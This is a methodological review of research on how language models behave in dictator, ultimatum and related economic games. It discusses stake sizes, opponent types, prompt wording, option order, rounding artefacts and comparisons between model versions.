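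The vector came from prompts that tell the model to be selfish or fair, so steering is best understood as a strong form of instruction. It shows how far a model's offers can be moved, but not what the model would offer without steering. More interestingly, a vector built from a story about currency trading changed offers in the dictator game, which suggests that the models represent fairness in a similar way in both tasks. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would strengthen this evidence. Extreme steering can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model might answer 0.5 because it is a common number.

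### Whether the preferences are structured

Cook and colleagues conclude that language models have structured preferences, but that researchers can shift them. They call the preferences consistent because offers hardly depended on the size of the sum. They also say the Fehr–Schmidt function explains the preferences well, because the estimated noise was small. This second argument is weak because, as they note, the function is flexible enough to explain essentially any behaviour in this game, so we learn little about the model from a good fit. The noise is also not especially small. With the published values for Mistral Small 3.1, an equal split is only about twice as likely as an offer of 40%.

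The first argument supports the narrower claim that each model tends to give similar answers when the role and description stay the same. That claim is compatible with Mistral Small 3.1 offering near 0 in one role and near half in another, so someone who knows the model but not the prompt couldn't predict the offer.

The paper's second experiment is a harder test because many patterns of answers would not fit the theory. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and a wage offer, and must either accept the wage permanently or wait for another offer. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage the model accepts reveals its discount factor, which is how much it values income one period later relative to income now. The researchers first checked whether each set of answers switched from rejecting to accepting as wages rose. Gemma 3's answers did so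 nearly every time, whereas Mistral v0.3 accepted almost every offer.

Models that passed still had unstable discount factors. The averages mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and the standard deviation was usually 0.2 to 0.3 even for a single model and description. Describing the decision as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Because the estimates moved in opposite directions, a researcher couldn't correct for the description by adjusting every model's estimate by the same amount. Personas explained only about 1% of the variation in Gemma 3's answers here, although they explained most of the variation in its dictator game answers.

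## Changing the stakes and the opponent

A larger sum or a different opponent changes the decision, so a model with stable preferences may still change its offer. A proposer who offers half of $10 but a third of $10,000 may be following the same rule both times, because a responder who rejects a third of $10,000 gives up far more money.

Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every term of the utility by ten, so the best offer and the rejection threshold stay the same as percentages. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) relies on the same property in the prisoner's dilemma, where multiplying all payoffs by a constant leaves each player's best choice unchanged. But in a 2011 experiment in Indian villages, Andersen and colleagues found that people's ultimatum offers fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000. A stable preference is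 therefore compatible with shares that stay constant or fall steadily as the stakes rise, but shares that jump up and down are hard to explain by any preference.

A model's stakes are also only numbers in a prompt, and even people can choose differently when the money is hypothetical. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), an online experiment with 1,195 participants, hypothetical choices clustered more closely around the equal split than choices about real money.

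### Six models, four sums and four pairings

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) varied the players in the ultimatum game and set the stakes at $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a user, and the other player was either a person or another AI. As responder, the model had to state the lowest share it would accept. They ran each combination 50 times, after finding little variation in their first 100 repeats, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. None of the six models tested is a leading model in late 2026.

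| Model | Average offer (%) | Average threshold (%) | Change in offer when the sum is ten times larger | Change in offer when the responder is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 | 16 | −5 | +27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 12 | +6 | −24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 0.2 | none detected | +7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 36 | −16 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 10 | −6 | none detected |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 47 | −6 | +7 |

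The changes are in percentage points and come from a regression on the sum and the two player types. Four models acted more selfishly as the sum rose, GPT-5 mini didn't respond to it, and Gemma gave more. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a University of Chicago summary of the study, says the models act more selfishly when more money is involved, which is true only of those four. Thresholds fell as the sum rose for DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 3.2, rose for Llama 3.3, and hardly changed for the other two.

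Four models offered more to people than to other AIs. By contrast, *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that human subjects generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Offering an AI less could still make sense if the model expects an AI to accept any positive amount, but DeepSeek's own answers don't support that expectation. It advised users to offer an AI about 10%, but when it played the AI responder facing a person, its threshold ranged from about 27% of $10 to 13% of $10,000, so it would have rejected a 10% offer at every sum.

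Llama 3.2 and Mistral gave away more than half on average. Llama 3.3 did so when it played for itself against another AI, offering about 92% of $10. Aversion to inequality can't explain such offers. The models often explained their generosity as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, recommended "keeping $1 for myself and distributing $9 to the AI model". In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig also attribute the generous offers to the risk of rejection.

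Some of Llama 3.3's generosity may instead be a labelling error. It gave another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself but advised users to offer an AI about 7%. The required answer had one field for the amount to "keep" and one for the amount to "distribute", but the prompt also described the whole $10 as money "to distribute". A model that confused the two fields would report an offer of 8% as one of 92%. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the written explanations that the generous offers are not errors, but they quote only one explanation of a generous offer, and it is from Mistral.

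### What makes the behaviour predictable

Araujo and Uhlig call the models' behaviour "heterogeneous" but predictable from the stakes and the player types. They base this on how much of the variation in each model's offers a regression explains. The last column below, calculated from their standard errors and sample sizes, shows how far a typical offer lies from the regression's prediction.

| Model | Explained by the sum alone | Explained by the sum, the players and their interactions | Typical remaining error (points) |
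|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9% | 94% | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | 7% | 89% | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 29% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 37% | 84% | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 5% | 85% | 17 |
| Mistral | 8% | 14% | 20 |

The regression's errors are larger for Llama 3.3 than for GPT-5 mini, even though it explains 85% of the variation in Llama 3.3's offers and only 29% in GPT-5 mini's. Llama 3.3's offers varied much more, so the unexplained 15% still leaves larger errors.

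The interactions also don't follow a simple rule. When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, its estimated offer fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. Against a person, it offered 50% at every sum. When it advised a user, it recommended offering 10% to an AI at every sum, and between 46% and 49% to a person. The average drop of 5 points per tenfold increase in the sum therefore comes almost entirely from the first of these four pairings.

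Each pairing had only one wording, repeated with different sums. The prompts for the two opponents are well matched when the model plays for itself, because "another artificial intelligence model" simply becomes "a person". The adviser prompts differ more, since they open with a request for help with "an economic problem". The regression shows that someone who has seen a model's answers to these prompts can predict its answers to the same prompts. The study did not test whether DeepSeek would still drop to 6% if the $10,000 question were phrased differently.

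### Ten models under instructions written for people

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from the Indian experiment. They used the experiment's four sums and added a fifth sum, 200,000 rupees. The models started with either no wealth or 493 rupees. They were asked each question 150 times at the provider's default temperature. Two model names are uncertain because the paper's list of identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model the paper calls GPT-5.1, and Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.

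Andersen and colleagues wanted to see low offers, so they explained in the instructions that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. This helps explain why the human offers were well below the usual 40%. The table shows the average ultimatum offers as percentages of the sum.

| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
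|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
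| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers, as a share of the stakes, at every step, and Polachek and colleagues suggest that it can take the value of the stakes into account. But a proposer who always offered 1 rupee would show the same pattern, with offers falling from 5% to 0.5% to 0.05% and so on. Gemini's average offer was about 1 rupee out of 20 and 3 out of 200, so much of its decline may come from following the advice to offer the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers fell by 10 points after the smallest sum and then stayed close to that level, but increases of about 2 points meant that they did not fall at every step.

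A fitted trend can also mislead. In the paper's regression, the stake effect for GPT-3.5 Turbo is zero, even though its offers rose by 30 points and then fell back.

Sampling noise doesn't explain these jumps. In all 300 answers at each sum, Sonnet 4.5 as dictator gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly 20% of 2,000 rupees. Its test-retest reliability was perfect at these four sums, yet its answers for 20 and 200 rupees gave no reason to expect its answer for 2,000.

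GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as a proposer worried about rejection should. The other five models mostly did the opposite. GPT-4 gave 48% to 50% as dictator but offered only 17% to 32% when the other player could refuse. Polachek and colleagues see this as a failure to distinguish between the games. The prompts may instead be responsible, because the ultimatum instructions include a longer argument for a minimal offer. A model swayed by this argument might offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the rules. Running both games without the argument would show which explanation is right.

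### Prior wealth and a repeated sentence

Nine models made lower ultimatum offers when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees. Offers fell by about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and 1 to 4 for the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers rose by 1 point. Wealth had no significant effect on people in the original experiment. The effect of wealth was more consistent across models than the effect of stakes, but the test of the models used only one positive amount, stated in one sentence. The models may have responded to the wealth itself or just to another number near the start of the prompt.

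Polachek and colleagues also tested an instruction to behave like a person, which they predicted would raise offers. Offers rose significantly in six models: by 30 points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1, 15 for GPT-4, 8 for DeepSeek-R1, 5 for GPT-4o and 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They barely changed for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 7 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Both versions of the prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and the "human emphasis" version only repeated this just before the answer. The repetition adds no information, so the change is closer to a rewording than to a new decision. Shifts of 20 or 30 points are therefore a serious failure of parallel-forms reliability.

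The repeated sentence also changed how some models responded to stakes. Without it, a tenfold increase in the sum lowered Opus 4.1's offers by an estimated 4.4 points, close to the human figure of 4.6. With it, the drop was only 0.5 points. A researcher who had used only the prompt without the sentence could have concluded that Opus responds to stakes much as people do. With the sentence, Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% every time, whatever the sum or its wealth.

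### When whole numbers look like a preference

Small sums create a further problem if the model must make whole-number offers. In the 2025 study by Corazzini and colleagues, Gemma-7B divided sums of 2 to 10, and its apparent aversion to inequality may come largely from their small size.

A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a responder rejects only an offer of 0, its threshold is 1 unit at every sum. For a sum of N, the threshold share is 1/N, and the formula α = s/(1 − 2s) gives

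α = (1/N) / (1 − 2/N) = 1/(N − 2)

The estimated α falls from 1 for a sum of 3 to 0.125 for a sum of 10. The formula doesn't work for a sum of 2, where 1 unit is an equal split. The average estimate over sums from 3 to 10 is 0.34, although the responder's true α is 0. The paper reports 0.454 for Gemma. It doesn't explain how it combined the sums, but if it used a simple average, the grid alone would produce three quarters of that value.

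Offers have the same problem, because odd sums can't be split equally. A proposer who always aims for half and rounds down offers 33% of 3, 40% of 5, 43% of 7 and 44% of 9. Rounding alone lowers its average offer over all nine sums to 45.6% and gives its offers a standard deviation of about 6 points. Gemma's average offers were between 46% and 48% when the prompts gave the players male or female names, so a simple habit of splitting equally fits them about as well as a more complicated preference does.

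Corazzini and colleagues planned to measure consistency both within and across sums. For repeats at the same sum, they report an average standard deviation of 5.95% with a male responder and 7.74% with a female one. They give no figure across sums, and say only that offers were consistent across the gender pairings. A standard deviation across sums could be evidence of an unstable preference only if it exceeded the variation that rounding produces.

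### Telling a rule from an accident

To show that a model responds systematically to stakes, a researcher should state the expected direction before collecting the data. Otherwise, they could explain a rise, a fall or no change as sensible behaviour after the fact. The amounts to be split should also allow the same percentage shares, as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 do, so that rounding can't create a trend.

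The researcher should then repeat the comparison with new wordings. Suppose the researcher uses ten independently written prompts to test the prediction that offers fall as the sum rises from 100 to 10,000. If stakes had no effect and each prompt were equally likely to produce a rise or a fall, the chance of nine or more falls would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. If a model's offers did fall on nine or more prompts, its profile would have to state how they depend on the sum.

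*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) comes closest to such a repetition, although it tests new models rather than new wordings. It applied Araujo and Uhlig's design to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five made average offers between 30% and 47%, offered 4 to 25 points more to people than to AIs, and lowered their thresholds as the sum rose. The effect of the sum on offers again differed between models. Four of the six earlier models and all five new ones offered more to people than to AIs, which makes this the best-supported pattern here.

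The size of Gu's sample is hard to interpret. Four pairings, four sums, ten repeats and five models would give 800 answers per role, but Gu counts 6,832 offers and 8,532 thresholds. If many of these come from the same prompts or conversations, the number of independent answers is much smaller than these totals.

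## Reordering the options and testing thresholds with a fixed list of offers

A model with stable preferences should give the same answer whether "accept" or "reject" is listed first, because the order of the options, unlike a larger sum or a different opponent, is no reason to change it. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf tested changes of this kind with SILICA, a set of economic games he built for auditing language models. He also showed responders a fixed list of offers under two sets of payoffs to find out whether their rejection thresholds depend on the payoff from rejecting.

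The twelve models were open-weight versions of Qwen, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-3, plus R1-Distill, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. All fit on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf wrote a baseline prompt for each game and then changed one feature at a time. Some changes only presented the same information differently, by swapping the order of the two actions, laying out the persona as a table instead of a sentence, renaming the players, or reformatting the earlier rounds. The other changes, which he calls design-level, altered the prompt's content or how the model produced its answer. They included a different persona, moral wording, an instruction to reason step by step, and a different temperature.

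After correction for the number of tests, 8 of 71 re-rendering comparisons (11%) were significant, compared with 56 of 111 design-level comparisons (50%). The comparisons come from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, and a naming game in which players try to settle on the same word; none of these is a bargaining game.

Bin Tareaf concludes that most of the models' sensitivity is a defensible response to content. This is true of the personas, since Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B stopped cooperating altogether when he described the player as self-interested, as the description implies. But a new temperature or an instruction to reason step by step adds no information about the game, and the instruction alone cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. Some of the 56 design-level shifts are therefore also evidence of unreliability, and 8 in 71 understates how often the answers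 depended on details that shouldn't matter.

The largest effect of action order appeared in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Swapping the order of the two actions, with the same words and payoffs, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 points, from a baseline of 85%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points, from 94%. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, a 2024 paper, had already found that Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever action came first.

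Layout also affects newer commercial models, though to very different degrees. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varied the format of the persona in a prisoner's dilemma and reports sensitivity scores of 0.315 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.271 for GPT-5.2, 0.101 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.070 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the players interacted, the difference between plain and tabular personas shrank for Claude and GPT-5.2 but grew for Gemini. A layout effect measured in isolated decisions may therefore differ in size once the models play each other.

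### How far the ultimatum offers moved

The ultimatum game had too few runs for the same tests to reach significance at the 5% level. Each changed prompt had two runs of 50 games, and the baseline had six. A rank test comparing two runs with six has only 28 possible arrangements, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/28, or about 7%. Bin Tareaf presents these results as descriptive.

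Two models' average offers still varied widely. Across the baseline and all the re-rendered prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest average offer was 48 points for Qwen3-8B and 49 points for Qwen3-4B, but zero for Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B.

These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise between runs, because the baseline offers had a standard deviation of 5 points for Qwen3-8B and almost zero for Qwen3-4B. But a gap alone doesn't show which change caused it or how much that change moved the offers. Qwen3-8B offered 22% at baseline, so a gap of 48 points puts its highest average between 48% and 70%, and at least one re-rendered prompt must have raised its offers by 26 points or more. Qwen3-4B offered 50% at baseline, and its offers could have fallen almost to zero, risen to nearly the whole sum, or moved about 25 points in each direction.

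Action order is probably not the cause, since a proposer names an amount rather than choosing between two listed actions. *LLM economicus?* (2024) left the ultimatum game out of its option-order test because the game wasn't multiple choice. Among the other games it tested, reordering and relabelling the options shifted choices in only one, and only slightly, for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. But changing the requested answer format significantly changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour as an ultimatum proposer, so an offer can depend on presentation even when there are no options to reorder.

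At baseline, the twelve models' average offers ranged from 20% to 60%. Only Qwen2.5-14B passed Bin Tareaf's equivalence test, which used a preset margin of 5 points around the human average of 40%. It offered 40% at baseline and under every re-rendered prompt, but its rejection threshold was much less stable.

### Paying the responder to reject

In Bin Tareaf's variant of the ultimatum game, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder who cares only about money should reject anything below 40, accept anything above it, and be indifferent at 40. A model that rejects low offers because people usually do would ignore this payment and keep its old threshold.

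Bin Tareaf treats a threshold of about 30 as the usual human one, so the two explanations make different predictions only for offers between 30 and 40. Both imply rejection below that range and acceptance above it. Seven of the nine models never faced an offer in that range when they responded to their own offers. He therefore ran the fixed list of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 under both sets of rules.

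R1-Distill came closest to the payoff-maximising answer. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. The table shows the thresholds that Bin Tareaf reports for six other models, along with their baseline offers.

| Model | Average offer | Threshold under normal rules | Threshold when rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 25 | 33 |
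| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49 | none | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | none, accepts everything | none, accepts everything |

The published thresholds may be one step too low for some models. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 10 to 30 and accepted 33. Its published threshold is 30, the highest offer it rejected, but a threshold usually means the lowest accepted offer, which is 33. Mistral's published threshold of 50 can't be its highest rejected offer unless it rejected every offer, and Bin Tareaf names only Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 as doing that. The general pattern still holds because the steps between offers are small, except for the one from 10 to 20.

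Mistral's move from 50 to 45 is the least certain of these shifts because it covers only one step on the list. Bin Tareaf's count of 540 games for Qwen3-8B means 30 games per offer if it covers both sets of rules, or 60 if it covers only one. If Mistral played as many, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points with 30 games per offer, or 6 with 60. A change from 45% to 55% could easily be chance, but it would move the threshold under the majority rule. Qwen2.5-14B's fall from 33 to 10 is much harder to explain by chance, because the model's majority decision had to change at several offers.

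Under normal rules, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, as a selfish responder would. But with the second set of payoffs, it also accepted 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40, which no selfish responder would do. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 also had no clear threshold in this variant, because their few rejections followed no pattern. The other three models' thresholds didn't change.

Whether a model shows a threshold can also depend on how the researcher asks for it. Llama-3.1-8B named a smallest acceptable amount when Wang and colleagues asked for one, but Bin Tareaf couldn't find a threshold when he showed Llama 3.1 the offers one at a time with a payment for rejecting. The payoffs differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a model can apparently name a minimum without applying one consistently.

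Project notes from LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, describe another method in which models write out a strategy for the responder. GPT-4.5's threshold was 20%, Llama 3.3's was 30%, and Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 all had a threshold of 50%. Mistral-Small's strategy was to accept offers of 50% or more and decide at random on offers between 25% and 49%. According to the notes, the models' actual decisions didn't necessarily follow these strategies.

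### Why an overall rejection rate is not enough

A single rejection rate would hide most of these differences. Suppose one model always rejects the four lowest offers on the list and accepts the other five, while another rejects each offer with probability 4/9, regardless of its size. Both reject about 44% of offers overall, but only the first has a threshold.

Scoring each decision by whether it earned more money has a similar flaw. When rejection pays 40, both choices pay the same for an offer of 40, so that offer is left out. Of the other eight offers, a payoff-maximiser should reject six and accept two, so a model that rejects everything scores 6 out of 8. Qwen3-32B gets the same score because it correctly rejects 10, 20, 25 and 30, wrongly accepts 33 and 37, and correctly accepts 45 and 50. Bin Tareaf recognises this problem and therefore reports thresholds.

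The list of offers also affects both measures. Six offers are below 40 and only two are above, so a model that tends to reject scores better, whereas a list with six offers above 40 would favor one that tends to accept. Reporting the acceptance rate for each offer under each set of rules avoids this problem.

### Memory, misreading or a taste for fairness

Bin Tareaf interprets a threshold as memorised if it stays near the human value whatever rejection pays. His clearest example is Qwen3-32B, which acted as if the boundary were about a third of the sum even when rejection paid 40. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. He concludes that, of the twelve models, only R1-Distill has a threshold that could be evidence of a preference over outcomes.

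A taste for fairness is the obvious alternative, and the Fehr–Schmidt function shows what it predicts. Let the sum be 100, let *s* be the offer, and suppose that a rejection pays the responder *r* and the proposer nothing. Accepting has a utility of s − α(100 − 2s), where α is the weight on having less. Rejecting leaves the responder ahead by *r*, so its utility is r(1 − β), where β is the weight on having more. The responder accepts an offer of up to half when

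s ≥ (100α + r(1 − β)) / (1 + 2α)

With r = 0, this is the earlier threshold formula. The next table compares three imaginary responders at different payments for rejecting. The one who dislikes inequality has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Payment for rejecting | Cares only about money | Dislikes inequality | Repeats a memorised 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any positive offer | 25 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 32.5 | 30 |
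| 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 47.5 | 30 |

When rejection pays 40, the selfish responder and the fair-minded one have the same threshold. R1-Distill's result is therefore good evidence that the payment affected its threshold, but it doesn't show that the model's choices depend only on its own payoff. The two responders' thresholds differ at other payments and under normal rules. If the proposer also received 40 after a rejection, the fair-minded responder's threshold would be 45, because rejecting would no longer create inequality.

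Fairness could also explain Qwen3-14B's result. A responder with α = 0.5 has a threshold of 25 under normal rules. When rejection pays the responder 40 and the proposer nothing, that threshold rises to between 35 and 45, provided β is no larger than α, as Fehr and Schmidt assume. Qwen3-14B's reported threshold rose from 25 to 33, just short of this range. If 33 is the highest offer it rejected, as 30 was for Qwen3-32B, its true threshold lies between 33 and 37 and could fall within the range. Bin Tareaf describes this model as moving only part of the way to the correct answer of 40, which is correct only for a responder with no interest in fairness.

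The same formula rules out fairness for some other models. Under the formula, a payment for rejecting always raises the threshold because β is below 1, but Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-32B doesn't fit either, if having no threshold under normal rules means that it accepted every offer. Accepting 10 out of 100 implies an α of at most 0.125. With β no larger than α, the threshold in the variant would then be at least 38, but Qwen3-32B accepted 33.

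That still doesn't establish memory as the cause. A memorised threshold should appear most readily in the ordinary ultimatum game, the version the training data are likely to describe. Qwen3-32B instead accepted low offers there and began to reject them only when the payoffs changed. Perhaps the mention of a payment for rejecting led the model to reproduce the usual human pattern. But it may equally have responded to the higher payoff for rejection and misjudged how much more attractive rejection had become. The match with the human threshold is weak evidence by itself, because a threshold at any of several offers on the list, from about 20 to 33, could count as human.

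Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers didn't predict their behaviour. If memory explained the behaviour, we might expect models that recognised a game to follow the familiar pattern more closely. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, because a model can reproduce text about an experiment without being able to identify it when asked.

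Misreading the rules fits several of the results at least as well. A model that misses the payment will keep its old threshold, as would one with a memorised threshold. A model that registers the payment but gets the recipient wrong might even lower its threshold. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly every offer under normal rules, including equal splits. Neither selfishness nor aversion to inequality can explain this.

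Recent models can misread simple rules too. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models understood the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger part of a growing sum or passing. Most models had a probability above 97% of answering every question correctly, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B were below 23%. The two GPT models failed one question almost every time. SILICA's responders could take a similar test, with questions such as how many points they would receive for rejecting an offer of 20.

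R1-Distill's success may reflect calculation more than preferences. It was the only reasoning-trained model in the set, and Bin Tareaf had switched off the Qwen3 models' deliberation mode. Comparing 37 with 40 is easy, but a model first has to identify that as the comparison to make. Rerunning the Qwen3 models with deliberation on would show whether their thresholds move to 40. If they did, the earlier thresholds would look more like mistakes in working out the payoffs than like memorised values.

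Varying the payment would separate the explanations better than using only 40. A memorised threshold should stay the same at payments of 0, 20, 40 and 60, while the other two thresholds in the table should rise at different rates. Listing "accept" and "reject" in both orders would also help, because a model that always picks the action in a certain position would otherwise look like one that accepts or rejects everything. Bin Tareaf made his criteria for memorisation public before his first run, but they covered only other games, so his reading of the ultimatum thresholds is exploratory.

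### Reversing the options in a questionnaire

Saponara and colleagues reversed the order of the options in the slider test, the questionnaire on dividing money that one of the human retest studies used. Each of its six items offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and another person. The score is an angle, calculated from the average points the respondent keeps and gives over the six choices:

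score = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

A higher angle means more weight on the other person. Angles between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative, and angles between −12° and 22° as individualistic.

The eight models, all run without reasoning, were GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Saponara and colleagues calculated the scores from the probabilities of the model's first token, so sampling noise can't explain a difference between the two orders. They ran each order with two system prompts, instructing the model to make its own preferred choice in one and to predict a human participant's choice in the other.

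Reversing the order of the options lowered the scores on average. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano became less cooperative, while GPT-5.4 became more cooperative. These shifts are a failure of parallel-forms reliability, because the allocations were the same in both orders. GPT-5.4 also moved from a self-interested score to a cooperative one when the prompt asked it to predict a person's choice instead of making its own. This change is less worrying than the order effect, because a model's prediction of what other people would choose can reasonably differ from its own choice.

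A habit of choosing by position can change the questionnaire score. A respondent who always picks the first option keeps an average of 78.3 points and gives the other person 66.7, for a score of about 30°. One who always picks the last option keeps 81.7 and gives 58.3, for a score of about 15°. Reversing the list swaps these results, so a model that always picked the first option would appear cooperative in the standard order and individualistic in the reversed order, even though its choices did not depend on the other person's points.

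The direction of the shifts fits this explanation. A preference for early options would lower the score after a reversal, as happened with Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano. A preference for late options would raise it, as happened with GPT-5.4. The average scores all stayed between 8° and 37°, so no reversal moved a model's average by more than 29°, though a shift within that limit could still change a model's category.

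Order effects in one task don't imply order effects in another. When Saponara and colleagues swapped the labels of the two actions in the centipede game, the same models' choices changed little. Foster found that order mattered most when neither action had an advantage, which may explain the difference. The nine options in a slider item often differ by only a few points, so a slight preference for a position may be enough to change which one a model picks.

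Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores shouldn't be interpreted as stable, human-like preferences. Averaging the two orders wouldn't solve the problem for a model that chooses purely by position. Its average score would be about 22.6°, almost exactly on the boundary between individualistic and cooperative, which a reader could mistake for a mild concern for others. Reporting the two orders separately would show that the model had no such concern.

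## Comparing successive model versions

Researchers compare two versions of a model by giving both the same prompt. The newer version may not share the older one's fairness preferences, and companies now replace their models every few months.

A company can change its model in three ways between the two measurements. It can bring out a new generation, as Alibaba did when Qwen3 followed Qwen2.5. It can publish a new release within a generation, as Mistral did when it followed Small 3.1 with Small 3.2, which is the same size but better at following instructions. It can also change a model without announcing the change or renaming the model. Users then have no new name to alert them that old results may no longer apply.

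### Names, dates and fixed copies

A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is meant to refer to one fixed release. An alias, such as gpt-4o, points to whichever release the provider currently chooses, so identical requests sent a month apart can reach different models. The models that Einwiller and colleagues tested include deepseek-chat-v3-0324, whose name contains a date (24 March), and gpt-4.1-mini, whose name does not.

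Even when a study uses a dated model version, the provider can change hidden instructions, default settings or filters, all of which can affect an offer. Providers also eventually withdraw old models, after which nobody can repeat the measurement.

Open weights avoid most of these problems. A researcher can keep the model's file, confirm with a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) that it hasn't changed, and run the old and new versions on the same day with the same software. The researcher still has to record the numerical precision, because people often run compressed copies that store each parameter with fewer bits. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open models, running three in one compressed format and one in another. Qwen3-32B was almost certainly among these four, since its parameters would need about 64 GB at 16 bits each, more than a consumer graphics card usually holds.

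### Offers under the same prompts

The table lists comparisons in which both versions answered the same prompts. The Qwen results come from Bin Tareaf, and the Mistral and Phi results from the Federal Reserve study by Cook and colleagues. The GPT and Gemini figures are averages over the five sums that Polachek and colleagues tested with the instructions from the Indian experiment. All offers are percentages of the sum.

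| Models compared | Task | First model | Second model | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | ultimatum | 50 | 60 | training, perhaps precision |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | ultimatum | 60 | 22 | training, size, perhaps precision |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B | ultimatum | 40 | 50 | training, perhaps precision |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | ultimatum | 22 | 35 | training, undisclosed size |
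| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | ultimatum | 35 | 45 | training, undisclosed size, perhaps reasoning |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | ultimatum | 2 | 37 | training, undisclosed size, reasoning |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | dictator, as adviser | 1 | 6 | training |
| | dictator, first person | 16 | 29 | |
| | dictator, as Player A | 44 | 51 | |
| Phi 4 and Phi 4 Reasoning | dictator, as adviser | 52 | 30 | extra training in reasoning |
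| | dictator, first person | 54 | 36 | |
| | dictator, as Player A | 45 | 44 | |

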